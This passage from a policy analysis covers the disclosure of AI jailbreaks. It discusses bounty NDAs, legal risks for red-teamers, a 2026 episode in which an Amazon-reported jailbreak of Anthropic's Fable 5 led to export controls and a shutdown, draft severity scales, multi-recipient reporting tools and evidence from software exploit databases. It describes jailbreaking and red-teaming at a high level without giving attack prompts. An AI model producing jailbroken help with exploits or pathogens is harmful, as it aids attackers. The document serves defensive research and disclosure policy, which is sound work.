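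Governments may also be unaware of attacks. Anthropic has promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks, which partly addresses this concern, but Anthropic decides which ones are significant. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to let researchers report attacks to a government directly.

They also argue that strict terms put researchers off. Their main evidence is critical comments on the Hacker News forum about OpenAI's bounty, including one from someone who said the work suited them but the NDA was "a lot to ask". The comments show that some people object, but not how many capable researchers stay away. OpenAI could answer that by publishing how many accepted applicants decline to sign.

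Their claim that people outside the bounties have "nowhere" to report a dangerous jailbreak safely is too strong. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information on biological threats, and Anthropic introduced it partly for jailbreaks that people had seen on social media. The form is a poor substitute for talking to the safety team, but it does let people report to the developer privately.

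There is a good case for keeping an attack secret when no fix exists. Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed help with a pathogen, and the developer has tried for six months to stop it without success. Publishing the prompt would give every attacker the same help, and the developer could respond only by withdrawing the model or making it refuse a large share of biology questions. The developer of an open-weight model could not even withdraw it. A publication deadline would put the public at risk over a problem that the developer doesn't know how to solve.

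Keeping an attack secret can make sense even after the flaw is fixed. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar systems. A prompt that no longer works on OpenAI's model may still work on a competitor's, or may work on OpenAI's again with small changes. Anthropic's rule against disclosing resolved jailbreaks is therefore easier to defend when applied to the prompt itself than to the fact that someone found a jailbreak.

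The benefit of secrecy depends on how hard the jailbreak is to rediscover. Research by one of the two critics found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. If attackers can assemble a jailbreak that easily, keeping one example secret achieves little. But the same result means that developers will almost always have unfixed jailbreaks, so publishing all of them would leave dangerous prompts in circulation most of the time.

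The two sides disagree less about attack text than they appear to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let an NDA cover full prompts and harmful outputs. They want researchers to be free to describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable delay, and to inform governments and other affected developers at any time. They also propose an independent clearinghouse to coordinate reports. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic accepted all of these proposals, public libraries would not receive any runnable biological jailbreaks.

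Attacks that elicit help with weapons should probably not be published in full while they remain unfixed. A library could instead hold a short record with the type of technique, the affected models, the date of the report and the date of any fix. This would partly correct the bias of a library that otherwise receives only fixed attacks, since users would at least know what was missing. The record should appear some months after the report, because attackers who learn of an unfixed weakness know where to look. For ordinary jailbreaks, such as those that produce insults or pirated song lyrics, the full prompt can be published after a deadline with little risk.

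### What a finder risks legally

A library entry that records a successful attack on a named, hosted model may also be evidence that the contributor breached the provider's terms. Longpre and Appel warn that terms against "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter research if a company reads them broadly. A scanner that sends thousands of prompts and saves the replies could count as automatic data collection.

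Providers can reduce this risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others, or about one company in five across the whole sample. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* recommends that a provider take no legal action without evidence that a researcher broke the rules. *Position*, the peer-reviewed paper behind that proposal, also calls for disclosure programmes with a broad scope, because a safe harbour is of little use to researchers whose work falls outside that scope.

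Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises no legal action against people who research and disclose flaws in good faith under its terms, but it excludes adversarial testing of models. Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports by email in the same document, though a researcher who sends one may have no safe harbour for the testing that produced it. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. A promise not to sue also does not stop a company from closing an account, which is the more likely penalty and a serious one for anybody who needs the account for work.

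No company can guarantee that a tester won't be prosecuted. The main US computer misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not broken this law by looking up a licence plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database. By that reasoning, someone who types a jailbreak into their own account probably doesn't commit a crime just by breaking the provider's terms. A prompt injection that retrieves another customer's files is much riskier, because the tester is not entitled to see them.

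In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The department can withdraw that policy, and companies can still sue under the Act. It is also uncertain whether "security research" includes getting a model to produce racist text or medical misinformation.

Copyright law creates another uncertainty. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act bans people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for one that would cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour, and the Librarian refused. The Office accepted that the research was valuable, but concluded that the main obstacles, such as suspended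 accounts, came from providers' terms rather than section 1201, so an exemption would not have removed them.

The refusal did not make red teaming illegal. An older exemption for security research remains, though it may not cover tests for bias, and the next round of exemptions is due in October 2027. HackerOne has since introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. Such a promise would do more to protect researchers from account closures and lawsuits by providers than the refused exemption would have. Tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download, carry few of these risks. This is another reason for public libraries to fill up with attacks on such models.

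## Grading severity and notifying every affected developer

The danger a jailbreak poses determines how long to keep it secret and how quickly to fix it. AI companies and governments have no agreed way to measure that danger. In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work under the Project Glasswing programme. Within days, Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

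On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

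Officials stressed that the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic called it narrow and said that only "verbal evidence" supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw the Amazon report through Anthropic, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

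Accounts also differ on whom Amazon told. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly went to Anthropic first, while the Miami Herald says Amazon's engineers gave their report to the Commerce Department on 12 June. Amazon may have done both. CNAS says the government acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately, which suggests Anthropic had some warning.

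Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. These tests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself, which might have produced something more serious with other requests.

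The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's tests were right, the fix withheld very little from attackers, and it blocked more harmless coding requests.

An agreed severity scale might not have prevented the shutdown, because the Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk and relations were already bad. But with a scale, both sides would have known to check first whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

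### The draft severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The model works at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
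| Breadth | How many attack tasks the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort a working attack takes once someone knows the technique | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Already public |

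Capability gain, scored up to 4, concerns expertise in hacking. A jailbreak scores lower if it helps only novices, or if an attacker needs expert judgment to pick the few useful answers out of many bad ones. Ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models instead. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes three grades of discoverability: the technique is public, an ordinary red team could find it, or finding it takes specialist work and the finder has reported it in confidence.

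The grader adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding points fits that aim if each point multiplies the risk by a similar factor. If one point tripled the risk, two points would make it nine times as high. A jailbreak that gives attackers no added capability would still collect points for being easy and well known, so a zero for capability gain ends the scoring and makes the jailbreak CJS-0.

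The total sets the minimum severity level. A grader can't lower the level but can raise it, for example if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon or if it has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic's examples range from a public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many attack tasks (CJS-4) to a textbook attack on a database (CJS-0). Other examples concern Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's technique would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were right and the technique could do no more than the report showed.

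### From a confidential report to a public library

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to discover a difficult class of software flaw, and reports the jailbreak to the developer in confidence. The developer doesn't fix it, and the attack later enters a public library. The scores below are invented and use assumed values of 0, 1 and 2 points for the three grades of discoverability.

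| Stage | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Library publishes the prompt | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Library adds a probe that runs it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Free scanners can find the same flaws | 0 | – | – | – | CJS-0 |

Publication alone raises only the discoverability score, because it makes the prompt easier to obtain without changing what the model can do for an attacker. A packaged probe can also raise the ease score, since attackers no longer have to write code to retry the prompt. The extra points move the jailbreak to a higher severity level only if it was already close enough to the boundary. Once free scanners offer the same capability, the entry no longer gives attackers anything they lack, even though it is still public.

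A maintainer deciding whether to publish an attack should score it as if it were already in the library, because a score that assumes the attack stays confidential leaves out the risk that publication would create.

Of the four axes CNAS proposes, diffusion suits this decision better because it distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a prompt. Anthropic's draft gives any public technique the maximum score for discoverability, even if the maintainer describes the attack but withholds the prompt.

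### Where the scale can mislead

A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, even if others could find it easily. A company that makes researchers sign an NDA can therefore lower the scores of the jailbreaks it receives, which reduces the pressure to fix them. Scoring this way makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the same technique, which is doubtful for the many jailbreaks that combine simple public methods. Graders should consider how hard the technique would be to rediscover and give little weight to a promise of silence.

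Comparing a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have can understate its severity when it works on several models. Suppose one jailbreak works on three equally capable models from different developers. If a jailbroken rival counts as an existing tool, each developer can point to the other two and score its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers would lose real help if all three fixed it. Graders should measure a shared jailbreak against what attackers could do before anyone found it.

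Poorly protected rival models make severity even harder to compare. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI needed less than $300 per model to break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but failed to break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak of Fable 5 gives attackers little if they can do the same task with a rival that is cheap to break. A severity score that reflects this describes today's risk fairly, but it also means a developer's scores can improve because a competitor has weak safeguards.

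The scale also leaves out where a model is running. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's servers, even with the same technique. CVSS has a similar weakness, and most organisations never adjusted its scores for their own circumstances. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a method that gives more weight to context.

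CNAS comes closer to covering this with a depth axis, which separates jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that keep working while an agent carries out a long task. Citing Anthropic's documentation, CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute built a single-exchange jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agents within days.

Finally, the CJS scale covers only cyberattacks. A jailbreak that helps someone make a pathogen has no CJS level, and neither do most of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

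### Who should do the grading

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to grade them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, and a severe jailbreak undermines that claim. Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to fix the problems. Researchers have the opposite incentive, because a severe finding brings them more money and attention.

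Anthropic's rule against lowering a level gives limited protection, because the company can choose the axis scores that produce the level. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish detailed criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the case in published statistics. Developers should also name the tools and models they used to judge capability gain. Outsiders could then repeat the comparison, which was the main point in dispute over Fable 5.

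Who owns the scale is a separate question from who applies it. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale maintained by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and prefers a body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP already has a draft scoring system, at version 0.8, for AI vulnerabilities in general. Its founding members include the writer at Resilient Cyber and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Moving the scale to OWASP would therefore reduce the companies' control but not end it.

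So far the companies have kept the lead. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria resemble three of the four in the CJS scale.

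Other groups measure different things. The score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* depends partly on how much prohibited content a reply contains. A reply that repeated dangerous but easily available instructions could score high on that measure and still be CJS-0 under Anthropic's approach. A library that published a score without naming the scale would mislead its users.

CNAS wants the government to grade the severity of jailbreaks. Two agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), would take in new jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models across the industry. Responses would range from a simple patch to identity checks or a public shutdown. The capability gain score requires this industry-wide testing, which no single developer is well placed to do. But the government was a party to the Fable 5 dispute. The NSA also breaks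 into foreign computer systems, so it may sometimes prefer that a weakness stay unfixed. The agencies would also authorise public disclosure, which could leave library maintainers waiting for permission to publish.

### Sending one report to many recipients

A report of a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to reach all of those companies, whatever the jailbreak's severity grade. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but only three accepted anonymous reports.

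Only CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had a system that did all of this and took reports about any company's products. Anthropic's system also did all of this but covered only Anthropic. The count of eight is also generous, because it includes programmes run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors.

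Reporting forms varied widely. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Most forms collected only a model's name, although developers said they also needed its version and how the user had accessed it, such as through a website or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had disclosed the flaw publicly or was about to, though recipients considered this critical for deciding what to handle first. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that warning a dozen organisations could take a researcher a day or more.

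FLARE-AI is an open-source tool that creates one report for many recipients, for example when a jailbreak works on models from three developers. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the tool stops the process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a reporter can complete up to 30.

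FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other software can process. It then suggests recipients based on the models named, in this case the three developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and AI incident databases. The tester can change the selection, or download the report and send it privately. By default, the tool keeps no copy on its servers, so a break-in there shouldn't expose a store of unfixed attacks.

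Some incident databases on the suggested list of recipients are public, so a tester with a dangerous, unfixed jailbreak should remove them before sending anything. Each extra recipient could also leak the jailbreak.

Most of the routing did not work when FLARE-AI launched on 1 July. Zhu and colleagues described a demo that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For others, it produced a list of recipients and a report to download. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FLARE-AI feeds reports directly into CERT/CC's process, but Zhu and colleagues did not say which organisations were connected.

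There is also no evidence yet that the tool gets flaws fixed sooner. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers file reports on real flaws with early prototypes, which helped them correct confusing questions. They leave for future research whether the tool leads more people to report flaws or helps recipients deal with them faster. They acknowledge that large companies will find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to the tool.

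### CERT/CC, the Frontier Model Forum and a clearinghouse

CERT/CC has coordinated software repairs since 1988. When a flaw affects several vendors, CERT/CC helps them agree on fixes and an embargo, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are available. No vendor can suppress the finding indefinitely. Few AI researchers know about CERT/CC, although it has begun to handle AI vulnerabilities and two of its staff co-wrote FLARE-AI. It handles only vulnerabilities, so a prompt injection that leaks a customer's files would clearly qualify, but a jailbreak that only produces dangerous text might not.

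Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement under which members can privately share information about jailbreaks and ways to stop them. Direct sharing is fast, and members can exchange full prompts that would be dangerous to publish. But outsiders can't tell how often members use the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to publish that information, and an annual count of jailbreaks shared and fixed would give attackers nothing useful.

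They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would go further than either. Researchers could submit jailbreaks throughout the year. The clearinghouse would grade them on a common scale with help from outside specialists, then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, the researcher could publish and receive a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long fixes took, information that NDAs on private bounties keep from the public.

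The clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submitted an attack, which could put off pseudonymous jailbreakers such as Pliny, though keeping names private, as 0DIN does, could help. The clearinghouse's store of unfixed attacks would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. The developers that paid for its bounties could stop paying if they disliked its grades, so it would need some income that didn't depend on them.

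Developers could also ignore a clearinghouse's notices. Piao and colleagues found that many AI vendors have no reporting channel, and a clearinghouse can't force a company to respond. The US government has more power to demand a response. An executive order of 2 June set up a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. It might be a suitable place to report a cyber jailbreak, but a jailbreak about pathogens doesn't fit well in a clearinghouse for software flaws.

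### Who gets the warning

Suppose a jailbreak works on models from two Forum members, on a hosted model from a company outside the Forum, and on an open-weight model that a hospital runs on its own server.

| Route | Two Forum members | Outside developer | Hospital | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Warned, if the first to know shares it | Not warned | Not warned | Learn nothing unless it leaks |
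| Clearinghouse | Warned | Warned | Warned only if there is a public advisory | Learn little until publication |
| Open library | Can test at once | Can test at once | Can test at once | Get a working attack |

Closed sharing also protects some people outside the Forum. A small firm that builds its product on a member's hosted model benefits as soon as the member installs a fix, even if the firm has never heard of the jailbreak. The hospital doesn't benefit, and neither do academics who want to compare defences or companies outside the Forum that make guardrail models. Membership doesn't guarantee protection either. Google belongs to the Forum, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models that FAR.AI broke cheaply in its tests.

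An open library reaches all of these people, including the hospital, but someone still has to act on the warning. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor. The hospital may have no one who can run a scanner, so a plain advisory naming the affected models and suggesting a filter would probably help it more than the attack itself.

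The best arrangement would be to share attacks privately first and publish afterwards. A clearinghouse could warn every affected developer, including those outside the Forum, and issue an advisory for people running open-weight models. After the embargo, it would decide what to pass to public libraries according to the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends a similar approach for benchmark material. It says the decision to release should take account of how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers to other models and whether developers can patch it, and should not presume complete openness.

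These criteria would favour full publication of an attack like the one Amazon reported if independent tests confirmed that weaker models could do the same. If an attack gives substantial new help and still works on open-weight models, no embargo is long enough for developers to fix the copies already running. A library could list such an attack with its severity level and the affected models, but should leave out the prompt until the same help is commonly available from other tools.

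## What exploit databases show about publishing working attacks

Security researchers published working attacks on software, called exploits, long before chatbots existed. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a software flaw, for example to run commands on someone else's server. Academics and security companies have measured how vendors and attackers react when flaws and exploits become public. AI attack libraries are too new to have a comparable record, so the software studies are the best available guide, to the extent that jailbreaks behave like exploits.

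### Names, archives and frameworks

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, run by the US non-profit MITRE, gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier. Log4Shell, for example, is CVE-2021-44228. Each record has a short description, the affected products and some links, so that vendors, scanners and customers can all refer to the same flaw. The record doesn't need to include an exploit. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), speakers stressed that CVE is a naming system and that companies need other information to decide what to fix first.

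Exploit-DB stores the exploits themselves. The security training company OffSec maintains it, and anyone can submit code. An entry names the author and the target software, and often gives the CVE identifier. Users download and run the code, sometimes after adapting it.

Metasploit, the framework that Rapid7 bought in 2009, automates more of the attack. A user selects an exploit, enters the target's address and chooses a payload, the code that runs once the exploit succeeds. The same payload works with many exploits, so someone with modest skills can combine parts that experts wrote.

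| Software institution | What it publishes | Closest AI counterparts | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A name and a short description | 0DIN's public reports, FLARE-AI's report files | No numbering that every organisation shares |
| Exploit-DB | Working exploits | JailbreakBench's archive, L1B3RT4S | JailbreakBench also keeps the replies; L1B3RT4S often has no evidence of success |
| Metasploit | Exploits with tools to run them | garak, PyRIT, 0DIN's scanner | The AI tools repeat each attack many times and need a detector |

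HarmBench's list of payloads has no real counterpart in software. People who attack software rarely need such a list, because a few general payloads, such as opening a command line, suit most purposes.

Some AI flaws get CVE identifiers. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a prompt injection in its Copilot assistant that could leak a user's data. Ordinary jailbreaks usually don't get an identifier, so two libraries can hold the same jailbreak under different names. A shared identifier would help maintainers spot duplicates.

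### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

Supporters of publication argue that vendors fix flaws faster once their customers know about them. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a patch each day while a flaw was secret, disclosure would raise that chance to about 5% and cut the average wait from 50 days to 20.

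The effect of disclosure is hard to isolate because finders choose when to disclose. Some may go public because a patch is nearly ready, which would exaggerate the benefit. Others may do so because the vendor is doing nothing, which would obscure it. The study also covers disclosure of flaws with or without a working exploit. A description alone may put enough pressure on the vendor, so the result is stronger evidence for telling the public about a flaw than for publishing attack code.

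### What attackers do after disclosure

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that finders published immediately with flaws that finders first reported privately. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their summary for LSE Business Review.

Attacks on the immediately published flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms. But they ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that publication made defenders deploy countermeasures faster, and that attackers then moved on to other flaws.

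Equal alert totals don't imply equal harm, because an alert records an attempt and early attempts are more likely to succeed. If attackers made 1,000 attempts while 60% of targets were unprotected, about 600 would succeed. If they made those attempts later, when 30% were unprotected, about 300 would succeed. Immediate publication also had a larger effect during periods with many new flaws, when security staff were busy. That is a concern in 2026, since some participants in the CVE Program's forum said AI had increased the number of reports they received tenfold or more.

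*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) looked for flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure. It started with malicious files that Symantec's antivirus software had linked to known flaws, then searched the download histories of 11 million computers for earlier appearances of those files. It identified 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to attacks before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest for about 30 months.

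Most of these early attacks were small, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000, though that was the largest increase among the 18 and started from a low base. Some of the growth may come from attackers repackaging the same exploit in new files, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains all of it.

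Secrecy hadn't protected the early victims, who had no patch or antivirus signature. Disclosure led to many more attacks, but it also let people defend themselves. The study can't show whether total harm rose, because it has no comparison group of exploited flaws that stayed secret.

### Exploit code released before a patch

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) is the closest research on publishing working attacks. Kenna, which sold software for deciding what to patch, commissioned the analysis from the Cyentia Institute. It covered almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, with patching records from nearly 500 organisations.

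When exploit code came out before the patch, attackers exploited the flaw 98 days earlier on average than when the patch came first. Organisations also took longer to fix these flaws, 63 days compared with 53, and antivirus and network signatures tended to arrive later. Kenna says the analysis ruled out every explanation except that early exploit code helps attackers.

That claim is too strong, because the analysis measures exploitation from the date of the patch. Suppose researchers find flaws X and Y on day 0 and publish exploits for both on day 50, and attacks on both begin on day 60. The vendor patches X on day 30 and Y on day 90.

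| | Flaw X | Flaw Y |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit published | Day 50 | Day 50 |
| Attacks begin | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Patch released | Day 30 | Day 90 |
| Category | Patch first | Exploit first |
| Attacks begin, relative to patch | 30 days after | 30 days before |

Attacks on Y appear to start 60 days earlier only because its vendor was slower; the attackers behaved identically. Some of Kenna's 98 days could have the same cause. The ten-day difference in repair times has a similar weakness, because the analysis counts from the publication of the CVE record, when customers may not have had a patch to install.

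Kenna also found that, among exploited flaws, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, at six times as many organisations. In its data, 6.5% of flaws had public code, 3.7% were exploited and 1.3% were both. Attackers exploited 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of the rest, so flaws with public code were nearly eight times as likely to be exploited. Cisco (2022), which had bought Kenna, cites a similar ratio of seven from earlier volumes.

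These ratios don't show how many attacks the code caused. An easily exploited flaw in a popular mail server attracts both criminals and researchers who want to publish an exploit. To check for this, the analysts looked only at flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. The gap in attack activity grew to nearly 30 times, but such flaws still differ greatly in how easy they are to exploit and how many people use the affected software.

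Attackers' interest can also come before publication. GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* (2026) found that 68 of 104 surges in traffic aimed at network equipment came before the disclosure of a flaw in the targeted vendor's products, typically by 11 days. Some attacks that seem to result from a published exploit may therefore have begun before it was published.

Ready-made code very likely still helps attackers who can't write their own. Together, the studies suggest that publishing an exploit before a patch probably does harm, but they don't reliably estimate how much. About two-thirds of the exploited flaws in Kenna's data had no known public exploit, so withholding code would not have prevented those attacks.

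### Time to exploitation in 2025 and 2026

Attackers now exploit some flaws before vendors patch them. Google's figure for the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch on average. A few long-running secret attacks can make the average negative. If attackers exploit one flaw 90 days before its patch and nine others two days after theirs, the average is about −7 days.

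Other security companies give very different figures. CrowdStrike found that attackers exploited 91% of flaws with public exploit code within 48 hours, and one within 35 minutes (Lagonsin, 2026, *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*). Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows slower exploitation in a broad list of flaws with new evidence of exploitation.

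| Time from CVE publication to first known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

CrowdStrike's 91% can't apply to every flaw with public exploit code. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for 10,480 flaws with 2025 identifiers, but found evidence of attacks that year on only about 420 flaws with 2025 identifiers, 4% as many. The CrowdStrike figure probably describes flaws that attackers did exploit, so it is better evidence of how quickly they act than of how likely a published exploit is to lead to attacks.

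The broader data also contain some evidence that exploitation is getting faster. The median time from CVE publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). But 30% of the newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. Old exploits remain useful because many users don't install patches promptly. Moody's found that the median time to patch flaws already known to be under attack was 87 days, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026).

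### Exploits written by AI

AI has made exploits much easier to write. In November, Google reported finding an AI framework that analyses security patches and generates exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). An attacker with such a tool needs only the patch, which vendors have to release.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack in August on print-management servers. One operator used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to write exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents broke into the first victim in under four hours, and the campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries.

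Attackers may not even need a patch to develop an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose own agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch. If rumours are enough, embargoes that depend on many people keeping quiet will be harder to maintain.

The number of exploited flaws hasn't risen in step with discoveries. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found that newly exploited flaws equaled 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 published CVEs and one confirmed case of exploitation, according to VulnCheck.

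This is good news about the use of AI to find flaws, much of it by defenders. It is weaker evidence about attackers, because counting flaws doesn't measure the number of victims. The August campaign had 395 victims but would add at most two flaws to VulnCheck's count.

AI has also added poor material to exploit collections. VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 identifiers, and much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. Participants in the CVE Program's forum complained that false reports had become longer and more polished, and so took more time to check. Maintainers of AI attack libraries should expect both from their own contributors.

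As exploits become easier to write, the case for withholding exploit code weakens, because attackers can soon write their own. The older studies may also overstate how much publication helps attackers today. If jailbreaks become just as easy to write, a library that withholds a prompt but describes the technique in detail will offer very little protection.

### GitHub and the ProxyLogon exploit

Garak, PyRIT and JailbreakBench are all hosted on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so GitHub's rules on exploit code matter to AI attack libraries. GitHub rewrote those rules in 2021 after a dispute over ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server.

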